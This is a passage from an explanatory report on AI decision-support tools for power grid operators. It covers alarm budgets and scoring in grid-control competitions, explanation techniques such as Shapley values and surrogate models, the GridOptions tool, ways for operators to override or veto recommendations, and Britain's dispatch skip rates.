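b(t + 1) = min(3, b(t) + 1.5/288) if it doesn't

An agent needed at least 1 point to raise an alarm. With a full budget, it could raise three in a row, but then it had to wait 16 hours for the next. Over the long run, it could average 1.5 alarms a day, about a hundredth of the rate that is acceptable under ISA-18.2. The difference makes some sense, because an operator who received an alarm in the competition was supposed to study the grid and prepare to take over, while many plant alarms need only a quick adjustment.

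### Scoring an alarm

Alarms counted only if they came between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. Any earlier, the organisers reasoned, and the warning was too unselective. Any later, and the operator had no time for a study. An agent that survived the week got an alarm score of 100. One that failed without a valid alarm got −200. For a valid alarm, the paper gives this formula, where d is the distance in minutes from the ideal time:

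score = 100 × (1 − d/25) × F

F is 1 if the alarm was for the right area and 0.67 if it wasn't. In one week, the winning agent raised an alarm for the wrong area 20 minutes before failure. Its timing error was 15 minutes, so the formula gives 100 × (1 − 15/25) × 0.67, or about 27 points, but the paper's table of results lists 42.7.

Squaring the timing error resolves the discrepancy, because 100 × (1 − (15/25)²) is 64 and two-thirds of 64 is 42.7. The squared formula also gives the other eight scores for valid alarms in the table. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, prints the same formula and table.

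The documentation for Grid2Op, RTE's simulation software, also supports the squared version. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* squares the timing error, although it halves the score for a wrong area instead of taking off a third. That function is for training agents, and RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* shows that the competition used a separate one for its alarm score. The printed formula is still probably a mistake, and anyone who reuses it would judge alarms more harshly than the competition did. An alarm in the right area but ten minutes off the ideal time earns 60 points under the printed formula and 84 under the squared one.

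The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%. The alarm score therefore added 30 points to the total for surviving a week and about 13 for the wrong-area alarm, and subtracted 60 for a failure without warning.

### What the best agents did

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks:

| | Xd_silly (first) | SupremaciaChina (second) |
|---|---|---|
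| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Failed weeks with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |

The winner planned up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an overload. SupremaciaChina mainly used rules that reacted to overloads and disconnected lines, along with a learned model of when an alarm was appropriate. It reacted quickly but used up its budget more often. In one week, it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, too early to count, and then ran out of budget.

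In the other six failures without a valid alarm, the last alarm came ten minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had cut an important line. The competition treated that as too late for a study. At PJM, operators have five minutes to act on a severe predicted voltage breach, so ten minutes' notice could still be valuable. How early an alarm should come depends on what the operator is supposed to do with it.

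The agents were much worse at locating the trouble. The scores suggest that only one of the nine valid alarms got full credit for identifying the area. Guessing among three areas should do better. However, nine alarms are a small sample, and an agent that flagged several areas may have lost full credit for doing so.

These results barely reflect false alarms. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day over roughly 130 simulated days, or about 80 in total, and gave valid warnings of five failures. Most of the other alarms only used up some of the agent's budget. A real operator might have carried out dozens of studies of problems that the agent then solved.

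The researchers also tested simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios that none of their test agents completed. The first rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for one that searched for remedies in a simulator. The second agent often fixed the overload, so the alarm wasted budget, and its failures had more complicated causes. Adding an N-1 check raised the counts to 21 and 13. If this pattern holds more widely, a tool's failures become harder to predict as the tool improves and operators give it less attention.

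### An assumption about people

Marot, Donnot and colleagues consider their framework validated because entrants had enough incentive to work on their alarms. That is evidence of how developers respond to a scoring rule. No operators took part, so the competition couldn't show whether people can handle 1.5 alarms a day or could handle ten.

The budget also leaves out much of what makes an interruption disruptive. An alarm uses 1 point whether it comes on a quiet night or during an emergency. A useful warning uses as many points as a false one, although the researchers say that relevant warnings strengthen trust and irrelevant ones weaken it. They describe the 35-minute target as adjustable too.

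The system could instead estimate the operator's workload directly. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues for this in computer security, where the software people use already produces data about their workload. A system could use that data to send requests to people who are able to handle them, instead of assuming "a tireless reviewer". A grid tool could similarly count open tasks, recent alarms and phone calls. Its developers would still need to test with operators how much each of these adds to workload, and operators might reasonably object to the monitoring.

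Even so, the fixed budget has the practical advantage of forcing developers to treat operators' attention as scarce. A company could start with a limit like this in a simulator and adjust it after watching operators respond. Enforcing the limit in a real control room would be risky, because the tool could use up its budget on false alarms and then be unable to report an emergency.

### Alerts about specific lines

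In the 2023 competition, agents instead had to flag lines whose loss they might not be able to handle in the next hour, before the opponent attacked. The operator would therefore learn about a weakness while the grid was still intact, as with N-1 analysis, but the alert concerned the agent's ability to cope.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* scores alerts after an attack on a line and has no attention budget. By default, an agent that fails within the hour gets 2 points if it raised an alert and −10 if it didn't. An agent that survives gets −1 if it raised an alert and 1 if it didn't. Let p be the chance that losing the line would make the agent fail. On average, alerting scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and staying silent scores −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. Alerting is therefore better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%.

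This scoring function penalizes some false alarms, but it doesn't count alerts about lines that the opponent never attacks. In a real control room, most alerts would be of this kind, because most lines don't fail in any given hour. An agent could therefore score well and still send the operator far too many alerts.

The French consultancy Artelys won the competition and described it in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Its agent scored 61.13 for alerts, against 48.97 for the runner-up and 46.55 for third place. The runner-up did slightly better at operating the grid and much better at avoiding cuts to renewable power, so the alert score decided the result. Artelys says the interface between operators and software is probably the most crucial problem still to solve.

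### Predicting the agent's failure

Researchers have since built separate models to predict when an agent will fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) used a dataset of agents failing and surviving in simulations of the 2022 competition's grid. By February 2026, LF Energy listed failure prediction, uncertainty modelling and an explainability dashboard among AINETUS's alarm functions.

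AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure* combines uncertainty in the demand and generation forecasts for the next hour with a measure of how unfamiliar the present grid state is to the agent. To measure unfamiliarity, a neural network that imitates the agent assigns a number to each possible action. The sum of these numbers is larger when the state resembles its training data. Unfamiliarity is the number of actions divided by that sum. With ten actions, a sum of 10 gives the maximum unfamiliarity of 1, and a sum of 100 gives 0.1.

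To train the warning model, the software simulates losing a critical line on the forecast grid and records whether the grid fails within an hour. The model learns to predict these failures from the state of the grid and the two kinds of uncertainty. In a live test mode, when a rule predicts failure, the software simulates the line's loss and prints an alert only if the simulated grid also fails. This should remove many false alarms, but it can't catch failures that the rule missed.

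One language model writes the rules, and another criticises them for false alarms and missed failures. A conventional program then translates each rule into English so that an alert can include the conditions that triggered it. The translation also needs checking. In an example in the project's documentation, one branch of the rule predicts failure when unfamiliarity is at least 0.79, but the English version reads "at most 0.79". An operator who read it would look for trouble in the wrong conditions.

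## What should an explanation show?

The mistranslated rule in AINETUS's documentation would make a poor explanation because it is wrong, though easy to read. An operator who sees a recommendation wants to know what is wrong, why the tool recommended this action, what the action will do, what the alternatives are and the tool's level of confidence. Developers have techniques for answering each question, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. For example, a prediction that an action will work can be mistaken for the reason the tool recommended it.

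### Four principles and five questions

NIST, the US standards institute, has four principles of explainable AI. Tirupati and Fu (2025), in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, set out how they understand these principles at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid:

- Explanation: the system gives understandable explanations of its decisions and processes.
- Meaningful: the explanation suits the people who receive it and their expertise.
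- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its decision.
- Knowledge limits: the system recognises when it lacks the data or confidence for a reliable result.

ERCOT's case study is its forecast of large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can cut their demand, for instance when prices rise. An explanation could show how much the weather, the time of day, the price or stress on the grid contributed to a forecast. ERCOT already uses these forecasts, which predict demand without recommending any action. Tirupati and Fu's slides describe what explanations could do for ERCOT, but include no sample explanation and no test of one.

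The third principle is the hardest to check. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually drove the output, rather than merely sounding plausible. Operators can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, the way they can tell whether it is clear.

The table matches the operator's questions to techniques, using the low-voltage case at HOLSTO. The answers about the tool's reasons and confidence are invented.

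| Question | Technique | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong? | Contingency analysis | Losing the line from LOGAN to SPRIGG would pull voltage down to 0.80 |
| Why this action? | Feature attribution or a surrogate model | The voltage at HOLSTO influenced the recommendation most |
| What happens if I take it? | Simulated consequences | Starting GLEN L leaves the voltage below 0.92 |
| What are the alternatives? | Comparison of options | Shedding load at HOLSTO or at another substation |
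| How sure is the tool? | Calibrated uncertainty | Plans with this confidence level worked nine times out of ten |

### What is wrong, and what will the action do?

Simulation can answer both questions. Contingency analysis finds the problem, and rerunning it with the proposed action applied shows whether the action solves it.

The display should list the checks that the program ran and those it skipped, because these depend on the model. Many tools search with a "DC" model, a fast approximation that assumes normal voltage everywhere, so it couldn't detect the problem at HOLSTO. A full "AC" model includes voltage but takes much longer to run. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that a plan without overloads in the DC model may still fail on voltage, dynamic stability or the settings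 of protective equipment.

Even a perfect simulation shows only how the grid would respond to an action, not why the tool recommended it. Suppose a learned recommender proposes starting GLEN L because, in its training data, that generator usually ran on winter evenings. The simulation shows the voltage rising, but it would show the same rise if the tool had picked the generator at random. The operator has a good reason to start GLEN L but doesn't know why the tool suggested it, or whether the tool's next suggestion, on a summer morning, will be any good.

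A faithful account of why the tool recommended an action wouldn't establish that the action is safe. An operator with five minutes left to act needs the simulation more than this account. The engineers who decide whether the tool belongs in the control room also need to know what drives its recommendations.

### Why this action?

A learned recommender may combine hundreds of measurements in ways that nobody can follow. Feature attribution gives each measurement, or "feature", a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method uses the Shapley value from game theory.

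*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, and party C has two. A vote needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it together and none can pass it alone. If the parties join a coalition one by one, the second to join turns a minority into a majority and gets the credit. There are six possible orders, and each party comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Party C therefore has as much power as A or B, which the seat counts alone don't show.

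In general, let N be the set of all players and v(S) the result that a group S achieves. The Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For a recommender, the players are the measurements, and v(S) is the model's output, such as its score for starting GLEN L, when it is given only the measurements in S. The values add up to the difference between the output with all the measurements and the output with none. But most models can't run with measurements missing, so developers fill the gaps, usually with measurements from other situations. If they ignore how measurements depend on one another, they may give the model an impossible grid state,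 such as power flowing through an open breaker.

Developers also have to choose which output to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those outcomes, and found that earlier work often confused the three. The measurements that made an agent open a breaker may differ from those that made it expect the overload to disappear. An operator who asks why the agent opened the breaker needs the measurements that led to that action.

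SHAP, a widely used set of methods based on Shapley values, has several uses in grid research. *Using SHAP Values and Machine Learning to Understand Trends* (2023) uses it to show, in seconds, how each feature affects the predicted critical clearing time, which is roughly how long a fault can last before generators lose step with one another. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that studies often treat high-scoring features as critical parts of the grid. This interpretation needs care because the scores describe the model. If the model has learned something false about the grid, a faithful explanation will reproduce the mistake.

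One way to test an attribution is to change a feature and see whether the output responds as the attribution implies. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 features inside a language model. The correlation between the importance SHAP gave a feature and its actual effect was 0.26 in one set-up and 0.28 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. There was no significant agreement on the direction of the effect. Results for a grid recommender could be better or worse, but an operator would want to know whether a high line loading counted for or against an action.

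Attributions can also be unstable. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found that SHAP values were steady for models that detect faults but highly sensitive to small input changes for a neural network that models energy. An operator could see a different reason for the same advice every few minutes. The paper also scores "fidelity" by how closely the SHAP values add up to the model's output. This checks only the arithmetic, so an explanation could score well and still mislead.

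### A simple model that imitates a complicated one

Another approach is to train a simple "surrogate" model to copy the recommender, then examine the surrogate's logic. A small decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can follow.

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that switches equipment on a simulated grid of 14 substations. The tree had 100 endpoints and was trained on the network's choices in stressed situations, where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. In test cases, it picked the network's first choice 78.3% of the time and nearly always picked one of the network's top three.

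The network and the tree rely on different information, even though the tree looks like a good explanation of the network. The researchers shuffled one input at a time and measured how much this disrupted each model's decisions. The network relied mainly on line loadings, and the tree mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. (A busbar is a metal bar inside a substation where lines meet.) If an operator asked why the network chose to switch a substation, the explanation from the tree could be that a certain element was on busbar 1, when the network was responding to an overloaded line.

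The tree could match the network so often partly because two of the 219 possible actions dominated the network's choices. The shuffling test also has limits when inputs are closely related, as they are on a grid, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears.

The tree was the better controller, however, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the network. If a company used the tree to make recommendations, the tree's questions would be a faithful explanation by definition. This is a strong argument for replacing a complicated model with a simple one that performs as well. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested only one small grid, and warn that rules about connections may transfer poorly to different electrical conditions.

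Some surrogates imitate the original model only for cases similar to the one being explained. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) recommends measuring how closely these local copies match the original, too. The 14-substation experiment suggests that developers should check whether the copy uses the same inputs as the original, not only whether it gives the same answers.

### How GridOptions finds its options

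GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool, has no neural network to explain. It searches for ways to switch substations, and operators compare the results. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *C2 - GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. It plans a "strategy", the layout of those substations for every hour of the next day:

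1. The program calculates power flows for every permitted layout in every hour, both for the intact grid and after each possible loss. It uses the fast DC model.
2. It discards layouts that break limits and favours those that operators could leave in place for many hours.
3. It draws a graph in which each point is one layout at one hour, and each step to the next hour has a cost. The cost combines five objectives: low loading on the intact grid, low loading after a loss, few switching times, few splits inside substations, and little switching from one layout to the next.
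4. A shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest routes through the day, and each route is a strategy. The program repeats this with many random weightings of the five objectives.
5. It groups the strategies by the substations they affect. From each group, it takes the best strategy for each objective, the best on average and several with the fewest switching times. This usually leaves 20 to 30.
6. It tests these on the AC model, with the same simulator that TenneT uses in its daily work.

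The genetic search program that Westerbeck and colleagues developed uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of a single best solution overall. It sorts switching plans into 552 cells by the number of disconnected lines, split substations and reassigned connections. The program compares plans only within the same cell, so it keeps a cautious plan with one switch even if a plan with ten relieves more congestion.

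### From the overview table to the switches

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes in 20 steps how operators use GridOptions. After choosing the data, the operator opens an overview table for the default strategy, which leaves the substations unsplit. For each hour, the table shows the highest line loading with the grid intact and after a loss, and marks values above warning thresholds in yellow or red. It also shows how many substations need switching and how many are split. If some hours are red, the operator opens a second table to see which lines are overloaded and by how much.

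The operator then adds other strategies to the overview, picks a promising one and checks its line loadings in the same way. Finally, a drawing of each substation shows which switches to open or close. Operators sometimes skip the drawing because they have already memorized the switching. The same few displays therefore show the operator what is wrong, what the alternatives are and what would happen if they chose one.

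These displays are faithful in one sense, because the operator compares strategies by criteria that the search also used, not by reasons a separate program generated afterwards. But the search selects strategies with the DC model, and the operator sees results from the AC model. The AC results are a better guide to the grid, but they aren't quite the numbers the search used to select the strategies.

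In the first deployment, the gap was wider. A new list every day took too long to calculate and risked overloading operators, who had to understand each new strategy thoroughly before using it. TenneT therefore ran the search on past days and gave operators a fixed shortlist, which it could update about once a month after discussing new strategies with them. Only the AC test ran daily, so the table showed how each strategy would perform tomorrow, but tomorrow's forecast did not affect which strategies were listed.

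A comparison also can't show what the search missed. Groeneveld and colleagues, who include one of GridOptions' developers, wrote an algorithm that finds every optimal trade-off within set limits on switching. On a highly congested day in the Dutch grid, it found plans that an evolutionary search missed, with few switches and no overloads in the DC model. The researchers didn't test GridOptions, but its random weightings don't guarantee a complete set of trade-offs either. An operator who sees only complicated strategies may wrongly conclude that no simple one exists.

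### One line, three strategies

An invented example shows what is at stake in comparing options. Tomorrow's forecast puts one line at 118% of its limit after the worst single loss. The tool finds three strategies:

| Strategy | Loading after the worst loss | Remaining overload | Switching actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 118% | 18 points | 0 |
| A | 108% | 8 points | 1 |
| B | 103% | 3 points | 2 |
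| C | 97% | None | 5 |

These strategies form a Pareto front, which means that switching from one to any other available option can improve one objective only by worsening the other. A strategy with three actions and a loading of 105% would not be on the front, because B is better on both objectives.

To recommend just one, the tool needs an exchange rate. Let w be the number of percentage points of loading that one switching action is worth avoiding, and let

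cost = loading + w × number of actions.

If w, the penalty for each action, is 3, then A scores 111, B scores 109 and C scores 112, so the tool recommends B, which has the lowest score. It would recommend C if w were below 2, A if w were between 5 and 10, and doing nothing if w were above 10. An explanation could truthfully say that B cuts the loading by 15 points with only two actions. But the tool recommends B because a developer set w to 3, and operators can't object to that setting if they don't know about it.

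The table leaves the operator to decide how to weigh the measures against each other. The operator may also have information that the tool lacks. For example, one of C's five switches might need a crew on site, which is why operators asked for GridOptions to mark equipment that they can't switch remotely. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) collected such knowledge by showing operators proposed layouts and asking, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser.

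### Should the tool recommend anything?

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision support should usually avoid giving a single answer. He imagines two advisers, Bluster, who always announces the right decision and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI resembles Bluster because it explains only the machine's choice, so an operator who disagrees gets little help in judging the alternatives.

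Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which may narrow the options but presents evidence for and against each one and leaves the judgement to the person. The proposal is based partly on evidence that people often ignore explanations, or fixate on a recommendation and overlook signs that it is wrong. It also draws on research showing that experts tend to think of a likely option first and then test it. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it, a process that evaluative AI supports.

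In the invented example, an operator might propose B. An evaluative tool would list B's two actions and 15-point reduction as points in its favor, and the remaining overload, which would need redispatch, as a point against it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that people made more accurate decisions with a tool of this kind than with recommendations, though under-reliance rose slightly.

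Leyli-abadi and colleagues class GridOptions as evaluative AI because it offers several options with their advantages and disadvantages. But GridOptions fits only part of Miller's description of evaluative AI because, unlike Prudence, it can't assess a plan that the operator proposes.

The main objection to evaluative AI is that it takes time. Miller accepts that it will probably demand more mental effort, and recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) includes critical infrastructure among the suitable fields, but with the same condition. Operators have that time when they plan for congestion a day ahead, but not in the HOLSTO case, where they have five minutes to prevent a voltage collapse. Twenty strategies would be a burden in that case, and even three might be too many.

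Operators could do most of the evaluation before an emergency. If they compare strategies the previous evening and agree on a staggered plan, the tool can show the relevant step when it is needed, with the latest simulation and the main argument against that step. If nobody has prepared a plan, a single recommendation with a simulated result seems better than a long comparison.

### How sure is the tool?

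A confidence percentage beside a recommendation helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that actions given 90% confidence work about 90% of the time. Developers can test this by comparing stated confidence with results. The operator also needs to know whether the percentage expresses confidence in the forecast, the recommendation or both.

CORDIS reports that the AI4REALNET project has worked on evidential networks and conformal prediction, two methods for estimating the uncertainty in a model's output. Evidential networks estimate how much evidence supports an output. Conformal prediction can put a margin around a forecast. Suppose engineers rank 100 past days by how far the actual loading exceeded the prediction, and the 91st-smallest excess is 5 points. If tomorrow is comparable to those days, there is at least a 90% chance that the loading will exceed its prediction by no more than 5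 points.

In the invented example, C's predicted loading of 97% then has an upper bound of 102%. C is the only strategy with no predicted overload, but one could still occur, so the operator may want to keep some redispatch ready.

The 90% is an average over all days, so the margin could be too small on the stormy days that matter most. There is also no record of actual loadings under a strategy nobody has used, so engineers would have to simulate it with each day's actual generation and demand. Viebahn and colleagues list a similar check against real-time data among GridOptions' possible extensions. Until TenneT adds measures of uncertainty, GridOptions meets NIST's fourth principle poorly, because it shows a loading of 97% the same way on a calm day as on a day when the wind forecast could be badly wrong.

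### Do neighbouring control rooms need explanations?

Switching in one grid can change power flows in neighbouring grids, so operators there might need explanations too. A simulation study by RAND, a US research organisation, appears to support this. According to RAND's account for general readers, as more grid operators gained AI, those without it "struggled to make sense" of the others' actions, and the whole grid's performance began to decline.

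The working paper behind this account describes something different. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated companies that generate power and companies that buy it for consumers. In each round, one company could change how much it produced or consumed. It chose action a with probability

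P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′)),

where u is the company's payoff, T is how strongly it favours the best option, and the sum covers all the actions it can consider. Companies with AI considered every possible action. The others considered only actions close to their current one. No company tried to interpret another's move, and none received an explanation.

The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each level of adoption, from one to twelve companies of each type. Total welfare rose steadily when few companies used AI, but as more did, a growing number of runs fell into a worse state and stayed there. Companies with AI had a much wider range of choices and occasionally made a poor one, and the other companies couldn't take big enough steps to offset it. When the researchers limited AI users to nearby actions too, welfare settled at a stable level, though a lower one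 than with few unrestricted AI users. These results are tentative because the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the published model they had modified.

If anything, the simulations support limiting how much software can change in one step. The reason to inform neighbouring operators is ordinary coordination. If they know what the action is, when it will happen and how much it should change the flow on shared lines, they can test it in a simulator beforehand. The Shapley values behind the recommendation would add very little.

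## How does an operator reject, change or stop a recommendation?

Operators who understand a recommendation may still disagree with it. They may know that a switch is stuck or that a power plant has declared the wrong output, or they may prefer another plan. They can respond in several ways, from ignoring the message to shutting down the software, and these responses leave the grid in different states.

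### Seven forms of override

| Form | What the interface must offer | State of the grid afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | An expiry time, and a statement of what happens if nobody answers | Unchanged if the tool needs approval; changed if it acts by default |
| Reject | A quick refusal that also stops the same advice from reappearing | Unchanged, with the problem still unsolved |
| Edit | Direct changes to the plan, followed by a new simulation | Unchanged until the operator approves the edited plan |
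| Constrain and recompute | A way to exclude equipment or fix a setting and search again | Unchanged during the search, while the deadline gets closer |
| Stop | A halt control, and a list of finished and unfinished steps | Partly changed |
| Reverse | A tested way back, and how long it takes | Close to the original, if the equipment allows it |
| Switch off | Older tools to fall back on, and a list of what the tool was doing | Unchanged at first, but without the tool's monitoring |

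If an operator rejects a recommendation to shed load at HOLSTO, the risk of a voltage collapse remains, even though rejecting it can feel cautious because it changes nothing on the grid. The display should therefore keep showing the risk after the recommendation has gone.

Stopping a recommendation partway through can be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Strategy C in the invented congestion example needs five switching actions. An operator who stops after the third leaves the grid in a layout that is neither the original nor the one in the simulation. The software should check every intermediate layout in advance and mark where it is safe to stop.

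Some actions are also hard to reverse. *Skip rates*, a guide from NESO, which runs Great Britain's high-voltage grid, explains that a generating unit may have to run for a minimum time before its output can return to zero. If that time were four hours at GLEN L, an operator who changed their mind ten minutes after starting it would have to wait or offset its power another way. After load shedding, the operator can reconnect customers, but they will already have lost power.

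### Confirm before execution: a design from 2023

An early design for AI-assisted control came from enliteAI, a company in Vienna. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, took an agent that they had trained to run a simulated grid by itself and placed an operator between its decisions and the grid:

1. Observe: a program monitors the grid for unexpected events and lines that are about to exceed their limits.
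2. Propose: the agent searches for actions, or sequences of actions, that would relieve the problem, and ranks the best.
3. Simulate: the operator tests candidates in a power flow simulator and sees other safety checks, such as an N-1 analysis.
4. Confirm: the operator approves one candidate.
5. Apply: the software carries it out and goes back to observing.

The prototype produced recommendations in under three seconds, which leaves the operator nearly all of a five-minute deadline. But the grid keeps changing while the operator thinks, so the software should repeat the simulation when the operator confirms a recommendation. The published steps don't include this second check, or a step for when the operator rejects every recommendation.

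The researchers made switching plans for one wind forecast and tested them on four others, including one with all wind output 10% lower. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a second check matters because a few caused much worse overloads than doing nothing.

The agent also had a preference setting from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only), a simple form of constrain and recompute. On about 245 congested days in a simulated grid, raising the setting from 0.25 to 0.5 cut redispatch from 96% to 20% of its level at 0, and raised switching from 3% to 57% of its level at 1. At 1, with redispatch ruled out, 5.2% of the original congestion remained, compared with 0.4% at 0.5. An operator couldn't guess these effects from the slider's position, so the interface should show the old and new plans side by side.

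Another function of the agent returned substations to their default layout whenever the grid was safe. In a control room, this function could undo a layout that an operator had chosen, so automatic reversals should need the same approval as other actions.

Later designs let operators do more than confirm a recommendation. With GridOptions they compare strategies, and in Koster's patterns they set the terms of a search. The framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues includes functions that collect operators' feedback on the AI's help and learn from their actions.

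### Consent or veto?

The 2023 design requires the operator's consent before anything happens. At level 6 of the automation scale, the tool acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time, so a missed message counts as permission. If the tool proposes starting GLEN L at 18:00, just as the operator takes a ten-minute phone call, a level 6 version that allows two minutes to object would go ahead during the call, while the 2023 design would wait for the operator's consent.

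| Time | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The proposal appears and waits | The proposal appears with a countdown |
| 18:02 | Nothing happens | The software requests the start |
| 18:05 | A five-minute deadline passes | The plant is already working on the request |
| 18:10 | The operator finds the same problem and an old proposal | The operator finds an action under way |

Waiting for consent has delayed a correct proposal by ten minutes, twice PJM's shortest deadline for a predicted voltage breach. Under the veto system, a wrong proposal, perhaps based on a faulty voltage reading, has been in effect for eight minutes.

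A rough calculation shows when each is preferable for an absent operator. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, W the harm from carrying out a wrong one, and D the harm from delaying a right one. The expected harm is pW with a veto and (1 − p)D with consent, so the veto is better when

p < D / (D + W).

Suppose starting a generator unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm and delaying a necessary start does 4. The veto is then better if the tool is wrong less than 80% of the time. For load shedding, suppose a wrong action does 100 units of harm and a delay does 5, because the feared line failure probably won't happen within those ten minutes. The veto is then better only if the tool is wrong less than about 5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the risk that operators will pay less attention if they know the software will act without them.

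It would be reasonable to let the system carry out minor, reversible actions unless the operator vetoes them, and to require the operator's consent for load shedding. Both arrangements need a backup in case the operator doesn't respond. For example, the system could alert a second operator if nobody has opened an urgent message after a minute. When a countdown runs out, the log should record "no response" rather than "approved", because nobody made a decision.

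### Britain's skip rates

Operators departed from the advice of dispatch software long before AI tools arrived, and Great Britain publishes unusually detailed relevant data. Power plants and batteries there submit prices for raising or lowering their output. Control room engineers, whom this report calls operators, accept these bids and offers to balance supply and demand. Smith Institute's *National Grid ESO* describes the software they use as an algorithm that gives engineers economic advice on power levels. Like most dispatch software, it is a conventional optimiser rather than a learned model, so its record can't show how operators would treat advice from a neural network.

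A "skip" occurs when the control room accepts a more expensive action although a cheaper one was available. The skip rate is the skipped energy as a share of the energy that would have been cheapest to use. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the control room skipped 241 of 615 gigawatt-hours in July 2026, or 39%. The average from January to June was 31%, just above the target of 30%. The rate had fallen from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December 2025, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Dyke, NESO's director of system operations.

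These figures measure skips, not how often engineers reject the software's advice. NESO divides generating units and batteries into zones such as North, South, Wind and Battery, partly to manage workload and partly to suit its algorithm. An engineer could follow the advice for one zone exactly and still cause a skip because another zone had a cheaper unit, while an engineer who rejects the advice and finds something cheaper causes no skip.

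NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, a root-cause analysis whose main quantitative part ended in April 2026, supports this distinction. It rates the impact of individual operators' discretion as weak, the software's dispatch advice as moderate and the division into zones as strong. A weak cause changes the skip rate by less than half a percentage point and a strong one by more than two, though analysts also used other measures and some judgement. Operators' choices therefore seem to explain little of the skip rate, but the analysis has clear limits. Analysts found many of the relationships intermittent or contradictory, and NESO plans to make the part on operators' choices more precise.

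Some skips are deliberate and probably justified. When lines out of a region are full, the control room may pay a battery there not to export. The battery's owner may then sell the same power again for the next half-hour, and the control room has to pay again. Engineers sometimes pass over the battery because taking the cheapest action now would raise the total cost. The method assesses each five-minute period separately, so it counts this as a skip. In October 2026, NESO opened a consultation on ways to handle such cases consistently. One option is a rule to dispatch generators before batteries in these regions, instead of leaving the choice to engineers.

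### The dispute over batteries

Battery owners complain that the control room passes over their batteries too often. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reports on a trade body's open letter, which put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80% between November 2022 and May 2023. By NESO's present method, the rate for batteries was about 44% in July 2026, the same as a year earlier, while the rate for large gas plants (combined-cycle plants) fell from 38% to 26%. The 80% figure predates that method, so it isn't directly comparable with the 44%.

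NESO explains that engineers may commit slower plants early and keep batteries in reserve because batteries respond quickly. If conditions then change, the batteries count as skipped. Modo Energy, an analytics company, points out that batteries offered more than twice as much power in summer 2026 as a year before, but NESO took almost exactly the same amount in both summers. NESO, however, reports strong growth in its use of batteries. Both can be right, because Modo's comparison covers offers to supply power, while 263 of the 374 gigawatt-hours in NESO's July battery calculation came from bids, which absorb power or reduce output.

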